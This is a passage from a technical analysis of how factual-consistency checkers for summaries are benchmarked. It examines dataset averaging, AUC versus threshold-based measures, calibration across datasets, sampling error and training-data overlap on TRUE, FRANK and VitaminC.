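*TRUE* counts the 9% of sentences as inconsistent because it accepts only the source as evidence. Under that rule, about 24% of the sentences are inconsistent, and 15% are if annotators accept common knowledge. More than a third of the "inconsistent" labels would therefore depend on how strictly annotators follow the instructions. For GPT-5, 16% of the sentences were out-dependent or ambiguous and 6% were clearly unfaithful, so the choice of rule matters more for its summaries than the clear errors do.

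The prompted models that Ding and colleagues tested as checkers mostly classified out-dependent sentences as faithful, even though the prompt defined the category. Only a strict benchmark would count this as an error. For their yes/no score, the researchers left these sentences out and merged "fabricated" with "contradicting", just as *TRUE* merges NEI with refuted. So there is little dispute about putting contradicted and invented content into one class when the aim is to filter summaries. It is harder to decide what to do with content that is true, or that most readers would infer, but that the source doesn't state.

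### What an average over the datasets means

Papers often summarize results on *TRUE* in one number, the plain average of the AUC on each dataset. This average is the probability that the checker scores a consistent item higher than an inconsistent one when both are drawn at random from the same randomly chosen dataset.

Each dataset therefore has the same weight regardless of size, so one item in the smaller QAGS set counts as much as 268 items in VitaminC. Weighting by items would hardly be better, since VitaminC has 60% of all items and the average would mostly reflect performance on VitaminC.

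The datasets also overlap, so they are not independent tests. All five summarization sets use the same two news collections, and FRANK takes its XSum summaries from MNBM. A third of VitaminC consists of altered FEVER items. If a checker happens to suit XSum or FEVER, its score rises on more than one dataset.

Papers also differ in which datasets they include. *TRUE* leaves FEVER and VitaminC out of its main average because SummaC had been trained on VitaminC. Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *WeCheck*, average the same nine datasets because they consider fact verification outside the scope of their checker. Wang and colleagues give one average over all 11 datasets and another over eight, without PAWS. The table compares five checkers on each selection, including AlignScore, which was trained on datasets for seven language tasks, and LIM-RA, Wang and colleagues' improved version of it. WeCheck's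 average over nine datasets is the published figure. Its average over eight and the other checkers' averages over nine are calculated from published scores.

| Checker | All 11 | Without FEVER and VitaminC | Also without PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIM-RA | 87.0 | 85.0 | 83.3 |
| AlignScore | 86.2 | 83.9 | 82.0 |
| WeCheck | not reported | 84.8 | 84.2 |
| SummaC | 82.5 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| QAFactEval | 80.1 | 80.2 | 79.4 |

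SummaC is ahead of QAFactEval over all 11 datasets and behind it on the other two selections. Someone who compared WeCheck's published average of 84.8 with AlignScore's 86.2 would conclude that AlignScore is better, but on the same nine datasets WeCheck is ahead. (WeCheck had also trained on sentence pairs from PAWS, so even that comparison isn't quite fair.)

An average can also hide large differences between checkers. Q² and the NLI model trained on ANLI have average scores less than one point apart over nine datasets, but the NLI model leads by 13 points on the XSum part of QAGS, and Q² leads by 8 on DialFact. Wu and colleagues therefore report the variance across datasets next to the average. Converted to standard deviations, their figures are 3.6 points for WeCheck, 5.0 for the NLI model and 7.2 for Q². A low figure is a good sign, but the datasets differ in difficulty and label quality,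 so even an excellent checker would not score the same on all of them. For someone choosing a checker for news summaries, the scores on the individual summarization datasets are more informative than the average or the standard deviation.

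## How the scoring rule and the threshold change the ranking

The averages over *TRUE* use ROC AUC, which is computed without a threshold. To block unsupported summaries, a user has to choose a threshold that turns a checker's score, such as 0.62, into a yes or a no. Papers differ in how they set the threshold and how they count the resulting errors, and either choice can change which checker ranks first.

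### The measures on ten invented summaries

Suppose a checker scores ten summaries. Two are consistent with their articles and score 0.90 and 0.40. The other eight are inconsistent and score 0.70, 0.60, 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05.

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of consistent summaries that score above the threshold, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of inconsistent summaries that do. At a threshold of 0.5, one of the two consistent summaries passes and so do two of the eight inconsistent ones, so the TPR is 50% and the FPR is 25%. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, here 70%. Balanced accuracy gives the two classes equal weight:

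$$\mathrm{BAcc} = \frac{\mathrm{TPR} + (1 - \mathrm{FPR})}{2}$$

Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each label, where F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of the checker's uses of a label that are right, and recall is the share of the items with that label that the checker finds. At a threshold of 0.5, F1 is 0.40 for "consistent" (precision 1/3, recall 1/2) and 0.80 for "inconsistent" (precision 6/7, recall 6/8), so macro F1 is 0.60.

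| Threshold | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 50% | 0% | 90% | 75% | 80% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 25% | 70% | 62.5% | 60% |
| 0.35 | 100% | 25% | 80% | 87.5% | 76% |
| 1 (always "inconsistent") | 0% | 0% | 80% | 50% | 44% |

The AUC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the TPR against the FPR at every possible threshold. It equals the share of pairs of one consistent and one inconsistent summary in which the consistent one scores higher, with ties counting half. The checker ranks 14 of the 16 pairs here correctly. In the other two, the consistent summary scores 0.40 and the inconsistent ones score 0.70 and 0.60. The AUC is therefore 87.5% in the first three rows, which all use the same scores.

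Accuracy and macro F1 are highest at a threshold of 0.75, while balanced accuracy is highest at 0.35. At 0.35 the checker finds every consistent summary, but its accuracy is no better than that of a program that rejects everything.

If we keep the same checker but include each consistent summary four times, so that there are eight summaries of each kind, the TPR, FPR, balanced accuracy and AUC stay the same. Accuracy falls to 75% at the 0.75 threshold and rises to 87.5% at 0.35, so it is now higher at the lower threshold, as is macro F1.

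### Which papers report which score

*TRUE* ranks checkers by AUC, and FRANK's first results are correlations. Laban and colleagues rank checkers by balanced accuracy, with AUC as a second measure, and Tang and colleagues also use balanced accuracy. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) re-tested five checkers on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets that ranks checkers by balanced accuracy, and kept every threshold at 0.5. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses macro F1 on a sample drawn to have nearly equal numbers of both labels. *Schroedinger's Threshold* (Opitz, 2024) reports plain accuracy, with thresholds learned from other datasets.

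The five figures in the table show how this affects one checker, SummaC-ZS, on FRANK. SummaC-ZS is the simple version of SummaC that averages its sentence scores.

| Work | Measure | Where the threshold comes from | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opitz | accuracy | other datasets | 74.1 |
| Laban and colleagues | balanced accuracy | FRANK's validation split | 79.0 |
| *TRUE* | accuracy | FRANK's development split | 79.0 |
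| Laban and colleagues | AUC | none | 85.3 |
| *TRUE* | AUC | none | 88.6 |

(Opitz's figure is for the development split and the others are for test splits. The two AUC figures differ perhaps because the teams converted FRANK's labels slightly differently.)

The choice of measure matters most in comparisons with prompted language models, which often return only a verdict. Such a checker has only two possible scores, so its AUC equals its balanced accuracy. A checker with graded scores usually has an AUC several points above its balanced accuracy at any one threshold. On FRANK, Bai and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 76.5% for GPT-5, while the NLI model trained on ANLI, which dates from 2022, has an AUC of 89.4. Comparing these two figures directly makes the NLI model look far better, but its accuracy on FRANK was 82 to 84% with a tuned threshold and 74.7% with a threshold from other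 datasets. Even these accuracy figures don't establish which model is better, because plain accuracy and balanced accuracy also differ.

Even within one paper, the top-ranked checker can depend on the measure. In tests on FRANK by Laban and colleagues, the question-based checker QuestEval led in balanced accuracy, with 82.1 against 81.6 for SummaC-Conv, the version of SummaC that uses a trained layer to combine sentence scores. SummaC-Conv led in AUC, with 88.4 against 87.9. Both leads are too small to mean much, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference in balanced accuracy.

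### Thresholds learned from other datasets

Opitz objects to AUC because it leaves out the choice of a threshold, which every user has to make. A developer with a new summarization program has scores from a checker but often no labelled summaries of the same kind, so they have to set the threshold using other data. Some checkers may lose less performance than others when the threshold is set this way.

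To measure this, Opitz took 11 checkers and nine of the *TRUE* datasets, all except FEVER and VitaminC. For each dataset in turn, Opitz fitted a logistic curve to a checker's scores $s$ on the other eight:

$$p(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 s)}}$$

The fitted $p$ estimates the probability that a text with score $s$ is consistent. In the remaining dataset, the checker labels a text "consistent" if $p$ is above 0.5, which is equivalent to a threshold on $s$ at $-\beta_0/\beta_1$.

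Averaged over the nine datasets, the NLI model trained on ANLI had the highest AUC, 81.5, followed by SummaC-ZS with 81.4 and the question-based checker Q² with 80.7. By accuracy, Q² came first with 75.0, ahead of the NLI model with 74.0 and SummaC-ZS with 73.6. The ranking changed much more on some individual datasets. On MNBM, the XSum summaries labelled by Maynez and colleagues, BLEU had the lowest AUC of all 11 checkers but the second-highest accuracy.

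Opitz explains this by the spread of the scores. The NLI model gives nearly every text a score close to 0 or 1, and its scores have a variance of 0.24, just below the maximum of 0.25 for scores in that range. Q² uses more of the scale, which might make it easier to find a threshold that works elsewhere. Checkers that ranked better by accuracy than by AUC had an average variance of 0.05, and those that ranked worse had 0.12. This is suggestive at best, because there are only 11 checkers and BARTScore ranked worse by accuracy despite a variance of 0.01.

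### How much of the change comes from class proportions

BLEU, QuestEval, BARTScore and BLEURT (a learned similarity score) all had an accuracy of 89.8% on MNBM, the highest of any checker. Only 10.2% of the MNBM summaries are consistent, so a program that always answered "inconsistent" would get the same score. The NLI model had the best AUC on MNBM, 77.9, but the second-worst accuracy, 73.6%, because it labelled some of the summaries consistent.

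BLEU's accuracy on SummEval was 18.5%, almost exactly the share of summaries that are inconsistent (18.4%), which confirms that it was rejecting nearly everything. The likely cause is the calibration data. If Opitz gave every item equal weight, 78% of the items used to set the threshold for MNBM came from PAWS and DialFact, where the source is typically about a sentence long. BLEU scores are far higher when the two texts have similar lengths, so hardly any summary of a whole article could reach a threshold learned from such pairs.

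The class proportions in *TRUE* imply that rejecting every example would give an average accuracy of 56.0% over the nine datasets. BLEU averaged 56.6%, BLEURT 55.7% and FactCC 55.4%, so their order in the accuracy ranking is almost no evidence of skill.

The change at the top of the ranking also depends on whether MNBM is included. The rows in this table that exclude MNBM are recalculated from Opitz's results for each dataset.

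| Measure | Datasets | NLI model | Q² | SummaC-ZS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean AUC | all nine | 81.5 | 80.7 | 81.4 |
| Mean AUC | without MNBM | 81.9 | 82.2 | 82.7 |
| Mean accuracy | all nine | 74.0 | 75.0 | 73.6 |
| Mean accuracy | without MNBM | 74.1 | 73.6 | 71.7 |

Without MNBM, the NLI model drops from first to third by AUC and rises from second to first by accuracy. So the experiment is poor evidence that Q² makes better decisions than the NLI model.

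Q²'s lead still has some support, because *TRUE* had already published accuracies with a separate threshold for each dataset, and Q² was ahead there too, with 75.7 against 74.7 for the NLI model. Leaving out MNBM makes its lead slightly larger. These thresholds maximize $\sqrt{\mathrm{TPR}\cdot(1-\mathrm{FPR})}$, which is zero for a checker that rejects everything, so they don't reward a checker for following the majority. On MNBM, Q² had an accuracy of 66.5% with the threshold tuned on that dataset and 86.7% with the threshold that Opitz learned from other datasets. The tuned threshold gave the lower accuracy because it accepted more of the few consistent summaries but also wrongly accepted many inconsistent ones.

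Opitz also reports kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance and gives 0 to a program that always returns the same verdict. When the thresholds come from the other datasets and each checker uses the best of three calibration methods, Q² and the NLI model tie at 40.7, while BLEU gets 12.7.

The calibration method also affects accuracy. An alternative to the logistic curve is to choose the threshold that makes the fewest errors on the calibration data. When Opitz used calibration data only from the same kind of task, switching from the curve to this method raised the NLI model's accuracy from 66.9% to 77.7%, but Q²'s only from 77.0% to 77.6%. A logistic curve is also affected by the mix of labels in its calibration data. If most of those texts are inconsistent, even a score near 1 may get a probability below 0.5, and the checker then rejects everything. This could explain the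 NLI model's 66.9%, though Opitz doesn't test it.

The experiment's most robust finding is that checkers are less accurate without labelled data from the dataset they are tested on. Averaged over all 11 checkers, accuracy was 64.0% with logistic thresholds from other datasets and 72.3% when Opitz used four fifths of a dataset to set the threshold for the remaining fifth. The weak checkers lost the most. BLEU lost about ten points, Q² about four and the NLI model about two.

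*Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) supports using AUC. It compared measures as the share of positive items changed, and AUC varied least in how it evaluated models. The paper attributes this to AUC's use of all thresholds, and other measures also became steadier when averaged over more thresholds. This doesn't contradict Opitz, because AUC can be a steady measure of how well a checker orders texts while a user with one fixed threshold may benefit much less from that ordering.

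### One threshold for different summaries

Tang and colleagues found that, for every checker with an adjustable threshold, the best thresholds were higher on average for CNN/DailyMail summaries than for XSum summaries. XSum summaries reuse less of the article's wording, so even correct ones get lower scores. A single threshold for both collections will therefore tend to reject correct XSum summaries or accept faulty CNN/DailyMail ones.

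The way thresholds were set changed which checker ranked first on CNN/DailyMail summaries by BART, T5 and PEGASUS, the strongest summarizers in the data. When each checker had a separate threshold for each source dataset, SummaC-Conv led with a balanced accuracy of 70.3%, and QuestEval had 63.7%. With a single threshold per checker, QuestEval led with 70.2% and SummaC-Conv fell to 61.0%. The 95% intervals for the single-threshold figures are about 3 to 4 points either way, so they nearly overlap. Separate thresholds are also each set on fewer summaries, which makes it easier to pick a bad one by chance.

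Two checkers with nearly the same balanced accuracy can also behave very differently. In an example Godbole and Jia give from ExpertQA, a dataset of answers to experts' questions, GPT-4-turbo accepted 68% of the supported sentences and caught 53% of the unsupported ones, while a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck accepted 53% and caught 67%. Their balanced accuracies are 60.8% and 60.0%. MiniCheck would be the better choice for stopping false statements, but GPT-4-turbo would delete fewer good sentences.

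The difference also affects estimates of how often a summarization system makes mistakes. In one set of interview summaries, annotators found 19 to 20% of each system's sentences unsupported. GPT-4-turbo's estimate was 6 to 13% and a small MiniCheck model's was 30 to 36%, although both models had a balanced accuracy of about 69%.

Tuning the threshold for balanced accuracy can make estimates of a system's error rate worse. Suppose that 10% of a system's summaries are inconsistent and that the checker correctly classifies 80% of the consistent summaries and 80% of the inconsistent ones. It flags 8% of all summaries correctly and 18% wrongly, so the estimated error rate is 26%. A more lenient threshold might catch only 55% of the inconsistent summaries but flag only 5% of the consistent ones. The estimate would then match the true rate of 10%, although balanced accuracy would fall from 80%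 to 75%.

Godbole and Jia tested the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck on summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles. With the standard threshold of 0.5, its estimates of the summarization systems' error rates were off by 3.9 percentage points on average. When they tuned the threshold for balanced accuracy on one system's summaries, the estimates for the other systems were off by 14.8 points. Tuning it directly for a correct error rate reduced the average error to 1.9 points. The same pattern held in all four parts of the dataset they used.

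Balanced accuracy is a better guide when the aim is to compare systems. If a share $\pi$ of a system's summaries is consistent, the checker accepts a share

$$q = \mathrm{FPR} + (\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR})\,\pi.$$

The factor $\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}$, known as Youden's J, equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. With a balanced accuracy of 75%, J is 0.5, and a real difference of ten points between two systems appears as five. The systems are still ranked correctly even though the estimates are wrong. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues for the measure on this basis. When used to choose the model that would rank systems best, balanced accuracy cut the average loss in ranking accuracy to 0.033, from 0.067 with plain accuracy, and also did better than macro F1.

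The formula holds only if the checker has the same TPR and FPR for every system. This condition is doubtful, because Godbole and Jia found that checkers often miss errors in heavily copied text and reject correct sentences with new wording. A system that paraphrases more could look worse without making more errors.

### What pooling does to an AUC on FRANK

On FRANK, a program can get an AUC above chance just by recognizing which half a summary came from, even though AUC doesn't depend on the overall share of consistent summaries. FRANK's error rates imply about 713 consistent and 538 inconsistent summaries in the CNN/DailyMail half, and about 80 consistent and 920 inconsistent in the XSum half.

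A hypothetical "checker" gives every CNN/DailyMail summary a 1 and every XSum summary a 0. The table groups every pair of one consistent and one inconsistent summary by the datasets they come from. None of the papers reports the table's figures, which follow from the error rates that Pagnoni and colleagues published.

| Consistent summary | Inconsistent summary | Share of pairs | Result for the "checker" |
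|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | XSum | 57% | always right |
| CNN/DailyMail | CNN/DailyMail | 33% | tie |
| XSum | XSum | 6% | tie |
| XSum | CNN/DailyMail | 4% | always wrong |

Ties count half, so its AUC is about 76.5%.

The third column also shows that comparisons within a half contribute little to the pooled AUC. Only 6% of the pairs consist of two XSum summaries, so a checker that ranked these no better than chance would score at most about three points below one that ranked them perfectly, if its other comparisons stayed the same. If a checker had an AUC of 80% within each half and scored every consistent CNN/DailyMail summary above every inconsistent XSum summary, its pooled AUC would be 88% even if it got every pair in the last row of the table wrong. That is close to the leading checkers' results on FRANK.

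Separate scores for the two halves avoid most of this problem, whichever measure is used.

### How much of a gap could be chance

The standard error of about 1.5 points for an AUC of 89% on FRANK comes from a common approximation. For an AUC $A$ with $n_1$ consistent and $n_0$ inconsistent items (about 223 and 448 in *TRUE*'s version of FRANK), it is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_1-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_0-1)(Q_0-A^2)}{n_1 n_0}},$$

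with $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ and $Q_0 = 2A^2/(1+A)$. The 95% interval is then roughly 86 to 92. Several of the summaries are of the same article, which the formula ignores, so the real uncertainty is probably a little larger.

The FRANK scores of the four leading checkers in *TRUE* all fall well inside that interval: 89.4 for the NLI model, 89.1 for SummaC-ZS, 88.9 for SummaC-Conv and 87.8 for Q². Because all four scored the same summaries, their sampling errors partly overlap, and the difference between two scores may be less uncertain than it would be if the scores were independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is again about 1.5 points, almost as large as the gap between first and fourth place. On FRANK's test split, the NLI model was still first with 89.2, but BARTScore moved ahead of Q², with 88.3 against 87.8.

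Sample size matters less for PAWS, where the same formula gives about 0.4 points, and for VitaminC, where it gives under 0.2. For the two small QAGS sets it gives nearly 3 points. In *TRUE*'s own significance tests, which resampled the items, the best checker was significantly better than the second-best on six of the 11 datasets, but not on FRANK.

Averaging over datasets reduces the sampling error only a little, because small datasets count as much as large ones. By the same kind of estimate, a mean over nine datasets has a standard error of about 0.6 points for both AUC and accuracy. The change of leader in Opitz rests on gaps of 0.8 points of AUC and 1.0 point of accuracy. Even if the average includes the right datasets, either gap could be due to chance.

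## When the checker has already seen the test data

SummaC-ZS has an AUC of 97.9 on VitaminC, while the NLI model trained on ANLI has only 88.3. This gap is too large to be chance, since sampling error on VitaminC is a fraction of a point. It is probably there because the NLI model that SummaC-ZS relies on was trained on VitaminC's own training split, and the ANLI model was not.

A checker can be familiar with a test in four ways:

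- It learned from the dataset's training split. The test items are new to it, but the same procedure produced them, from the same kind of text.
- It learned from another dataset made of the same material. VitaminC contains altered FEVER items, so training on VitaminC is also some preparation for FEVER.
- It learned from the same articles, or from others in the same news collection, with different summaries and labels.
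- It is a large language model, and its pretraining data may have included the source texts, the test items or even the labels. Outsiders usually can't find out.

### SummaC on VitaminC and FEVER

SummaC's NLI model scores each pair of an article sentence and a summary sentence separately. The table gives all twelve entailment probabilities for the example from Laban and colleagues in which the last summary sentence has no support.

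| | Article sentence 1 | Article sentence 2 | Article sentence 3 | Article sentence 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| Summary sentence 2 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Summary sentence 3 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

SummaC-ZS averages the highest value from each row. Using the lowest of these values instead reduced balanced accuracy on six summarization datasets from 72.1% to 68.8%.

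SummaC-Conv uses the whole row because a single maximum can be a fluke of the NLI model. It counts the values in each of 50 equal intervals between 0 and 1, and a small trained layer turns the counts into a score for the sentence. With five intervals instead of 50, the counts for the first row would be 2, 0, 1, 0 and 1. Laban and colleagues trained this layer on 10,000 of FactCC's summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles, so part of SummaC-Conv was trained on data from the same news collection that half of FRANK comes from.

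VitaminC usually pairs one sentence of evidence with a one-sentence claim. SummaC-ZS then has only one pair to score, so its score is just the output of the NLI model, which was trained on MultiNLI and VitaminC. SummaC's method of splitting texts therefore has almost no effect on the 97.9.

*TRUE* left both VitaminC and FEVER out of its averages, but the results suggest that the overlap mattered much more for VitaminC. SummaC-ZS and the ANLI model tied at 93.2 on FEVER, and SummaC-ZS was on average 0.1 points behind on the nine datasets without this overlap. On VitaminC, however, SummaC-ZS was 9.6 points ahead. SummaC-Conv, which uses the same NLI model as SummaC-ZS, scored 97.5 on VitaminC but 86.7 on FEVER.

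The overlap also affects ensembles of checkers. Adding SummaC-ZS to the average of the ANLI model and Q² raises the AUC on VitaminC from 90.3 to 96.1, and *TRUE* reports the higher figure in its main results as the ensemble's score.

### What later checkers learned from

AlignScore combines scores much as SummaC does. It splits the source into blocks of about 350 tokens and the generated text into sentences, scores every block-sentence pair, keeps the best score for each sentence and averages those scores. Its training data is much broader than SummaC's. Wang and colleagues describe 4.7 million samples from seven tasks: NLI, question answering, fact verification, paraphrase, semantic similarity, information retrieval and summarization. The training datasets include PAWS and evidently also VitaminC and FEVER, since Wang and colleagues follow AlignScore's developers in excluding all three when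 averaging results on unfamiliar data. They also include DocNLI, which contains altered summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles.

In *TrueTeacher*, Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues (2023) instead used errors made by summarization models. They trained five T5 models of different sizes on XSum and used them to summarize articles from CNN/DailyMail's training split. FLAN-PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, then answered "yes" or "no" to whether each summary followed from its article, producing 1.4 million labelled summaries. It rejected 68% of the summaries by the smallest model and 14% of those by the largest. Experts checked 100 of the labels and found 89 correct. The final checker is a T5 model with 11 billion parameters, trained on these summaries and ANLI.

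*MiniCheck* has a much smaller training set, with 35,000 items. About 21,000 come from ANLI and were selected because earlier models had got them wrong. The other 14,000 are synthetic, and half of these start from a claim. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into single facts. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when combined. It then writes one document that contains all the sentences and others that each omit one, which usually leaves a fact unsupported. The other half starts from documents written by people. GPT-4 summarizes a passage in one sentence, then the researchers delete sentences from the passage and have GPT-4 judge whether the summary still follows.

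In the table, "yes" means that a score on the dataset tests the checker on unfamiliar data.

| Checker | Training data | FRANK | VitaminC | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI model in *TRUE* | ANLI | yes | yes | yes |
| SummaC-ZS | MultiNLI, VitaminC | yes | no | yes |
| AlignScore | 4.7 million samples from seven tasks | partly: CNN/DailyMail articles in training | no | no |
| TrueTeacher | ANLI, 1.4 million summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles | partly: same news collection | yes | yes |
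| MiniCheck, Flan-T5 version | 21,000 ANLI items, 14,000 synthetic ones | probably | probably | uncertain |
| MiniCheck, RoBERTa version | AlignScore's data, then 14,000 synthetic items | partly, like AlignScore | no | no |

The last row is easy to overlook. *MiniCheck* has a version whose own training set contains neither PAWS nor VitaminC, but it starts from the finished AlignScore model and so builds on all of AlignScore's training data. Flan-T5 raises a similar problem for PAWS. Its developers tuned it on a large collection of public language tasks, so a PAWS score is a test on new data only if that collection excludes PAWS.

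These differences have a large effect on averages. AlignScore leads the question-based checker QAFactEval by 6.1 points over all 11 datasets in *TRUE*. Its lead averages 15.3 points on PAWS, VitaminC and FEVER, which it had trained on, and 2.6 points on the other eight. The three datasets therefore account for about two thirds of the overall lead. On FRANK, AlignScore scores 88.7 and QAFactEval scores 88.5.

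### Cutting AlignScore's training data by nine tenths

Wang and colleagues tested whether AlignScore needed so much data. They trained models on the first 5,000 samples from each training dataset, then on more, up to 500,000. For a DeBERTa model, the average score over several benchmarks peaked at 20,000 samples per dataset, or 452,000 in total. For RoBERTa, the model that AlignScore uses, it peaked at 1.6 million in total.

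However, raising the limit also changes the mix of data. Small datasets run out early, so most of the added samples come from the large ones, and the decline may be due to their growing share. Wang and colleagues had also cleaned the data, removing four datasets that didn't help and samples with sources too long for the model to read. AlignScore's automatic method for generating wrong answers to questions had also produced many right ones, which they removed. A RoBERTa model trained on a tenth of the data after cleaning averaged 84.1, compared with 83.2 for AlignScore. That is good evidence that most of the data was unnecessary, but it doesn't separate the effects of size and quality.

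The smaller training set barely reduced the advantage on familiar tests. The table compares AlignScore with LIM-RA, the final model of Wang and colleagues, and with two checkers that had not trained on PAWS.

| Checker | PAWS | VitaminC | FEVER | Mean of the other eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 98.3 | 98.4 | 94.9 | 82.0 |
| LIM-RA | 98.4 | 96.8 | 95.2 | 83.3 |
| SummaC-Conv | 88.2 | 97.5 | 92.0 | 78.7 |
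| QAFactEval | 86.1 | 73.6 | 86.0 | 79.4 |

(SummaC-Conv's FEVER score here is higher than the 86.7 in *TRUE*, probably because the two teams ran it differently.)

About 20,000 training examples from a dataset are evidently enough for a model to adapt to it. LIM-RA didn't depend on those examples for FEVER, because it started from a public DeBERTa model already trained on FEVER.

### Familiar and unfamiliar news

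Training on one news collection and testing on another gives a better idea of how much familiarity with a collection helps a checker judge summaries. Gekhman and colleagues compared five ways of making training data by training the same 11-billion-parameter T5 model on 100,000 examples from each, all based on CNN/DailyMail articles. They tested the resulting models on summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles and of XSum's BBC articles, with FRANK split by article source. The table gives the AUC for some of the models. Falsesum, like FactCC, inserts errors into correct text, but it uses a trained model instead of fixed rules.

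| Training data | CNN/DailyMail tests | XSum tests | FRANK, CNN/DailyMail half | FRANK, XSum half | FRANK, both halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI only | 81.1 | 85.0 | 85.6 | 93.2 | 90.7 |
| FactCC | 81.2 | 65.1 | 81.6 | 67.5 | 84.1 |
| Falsesum | 87.2 | 69.7 | 85.8 | 84.5 | 89.8 |
| Falsesum and ANLI | 87.8 | 75.4 | 87.0 | 90.5 | 91.6 |
| TrueTeacher and ANLI | 87.9 | 86.0 | 89.6 | 93.9 | 93.9 |

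Falsesum scores 6.1 points higher than ANLI on the familiar half of FRANK but 15.3 points lower on the XSum half. A single score for FRANK hides most of this difference. Adding Falsesum's data to ANLI raises the pooled score from 90.7 to 91.6, even though the checker gets worse on the XSum half. The model trained on FactCC's data scores higher on the two halves together than on either alone, because telling the halves apart raises the pooled score.

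Gekhman and colleagues suggest that such checkers overfit to the kind of article they trained on, but another of their experiments suggests that wrong labels also contribute. They kept Falsesum's articles and summaries, replaced its labels with FLAN-PaLM's, and trained the model again with ANLI. The average over *TRUE*'s five summarization datasets rose from 80.8 to 85.3. Since the articles were the same, wrong labels must have caused much of the earlier model's weaker performance. Falsesum sometimes changes a summary without making it false and still labels it inconsistent.

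TrueTeacher was the only one of the five methods that scored higher than ANLI on both collections, but it gained 6.8 points on CNN/DailyMail and only 1.0 on XSum. Even XSum wasn't entirely new to the checker. The models that generated the checker's training summaries had been trained to summarize on XSum, so the checker was trained on many short summaries in XSum's style, though of other articles.

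With all of its training data, the TrueTeacher checker reached 93.6 on FRANK, 4.2 points more than the ANLI model had in *TRUE*. (The gain looks like 11.5 points in the results table of Gekhman and colleagues, which gives the ANLI model 82.1 on FRANK and 89.4 on the CNN/DailyMail part of QAGS. *TRUE* has these two scores the other way round.)

### Tests that share their texts

The test sets also overlap with each other. FRANK's XSum summaries come from MNBM, with new labels. Its CNN/DailyMail summaries come from the system outputs released with SummEval, which is also a separate test in *TRUE*. The overlap with SummEval is smaller, because SummEval has labels for 16 systems on 100 articles and FRANK has labels for five systems on 250 articles, so they can share at most 500 summaries.

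Some of FRANK's summaries are also in MNBM, so a checker trained on MNBM's labels and tested on FRANK is tested partly on summaries from its training data. Setting a threshold on the other datasets in *TRUE*, as Opitz did, has the same flaw, but the effect is limited because a threshold is only one number. Averaging across datasets also counts some evidence twice. Wang and colleagues report results on 33 datasets from four benchmarks, but FRANK, SummEval and MNBM each appear in two of them, and one version of MNBM is half of the other.

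A model can score very differently on two benchmarks that share summaries. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, the model trained on ANLI alone had an AUC of 93.2 on FRANK's XSum half and 73.9 on MNBM. MNBM covers more articles and includes the journalists' own summaries, but the 19-point gap suggests that the two groups of annotators also applied different standards.

### Skill or familiarity

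A good argument for training on VitaminC is that the dataset forces a model to compare a claim with its evidence, which should make the model a better checker everywhere. The gains that Schuster and colleagues found on adversarial tests support this. So do the results of Laban and colleagues, who tried SummaC with different NLI models on six summarization datasets, none of which uses VitaminC's material. The figures are balanced accuracies for the larger models.

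| NLI training data | SummaC-ZS | SummaC-Conv |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (photo captions) | 66.6 | 62.4 |
| SNLI, MultiNLI and ANLI | 69.9 | 71.7 |
| MultiNLI | 70.9 | 73.0 |
| VitaminC | 71.1 | 72.8 |
| MultiNLI and VitaminC | 72.1 | 74.4 |

Training on VitaminC alone is as useful for checking summaries as training on MultiNLI alone, and adding VitaminC to MultiNLI gains a little over one point, so what models learn from VitaminC does carry over to summaries. But part of the difference may come from the architecture, because the models trained with VitaminC are versions of ALBERT and the one trained only on MultiNLI is a RoBERTa model. Among the smaller models, where the architectures also differ, adding VitaminC raised SummaC-Conv's score by 1.4 points and lowered SummaC-ZS's by 1.6.

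A gain of about a point on summaries is much smaller than SummaC's 9.6-point lead over the ANLI model on VitaminC. A model may also score high on VitaminC and still handle numbers poorly. AlignScore has an AUC of 98.4 on VitaminC, where about half of the claims are quantitative. Yet when Wang and colleagues gave it a source that puts the Blue Ridge Mountains at "about 2,000 ft", it scored a claim with "2,000 ft" at 0.98 and the same claim with "2000 ft" at 0.02. This is one hand-picked case. On a larger test of altered and reworded numbers, AlignScore had an AUC of 86.4. LIM-RA had 91.8, but it was trained on 20,000 examples made in the same way as the test, so its lead is ambiguous in the same way as SummaC's on VitaminC.

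To separate skill from familiarity, researchers would need to train the same model twice, once on VitaminC and once on equally many examples from elsewhere. They would then test both versions on VitaminC and on new contrastive pairs, written by other people from texts outside Wikipedia. If $V_1$ and $N_1$ are the scores of the VitaminC-trained model on VitaminC and on the new pairs, and $V_0$ and $N_0$ those of the other model, the part of the gain due to familiarity is roughly

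$$F = (V_1 - V_0) - (N_1 - N_0).$$

If training on VitaminC raised the score by nine points on VitaminC and by six on the new pairs, six points would be skill and three would be familiarity with the dataset. The same calculation for SummaC-ZS and the ANLI model, with the other nine datasets in *TRUE* as the new test, gives 9.7 points of familiarity and no extra skill. This probably underestimates the skill gained from VitaminC, because those nine datasets hardly test number comparison and the ANLI model has 11 billion parameters, compared with about 60 million for SummaC-ZS.

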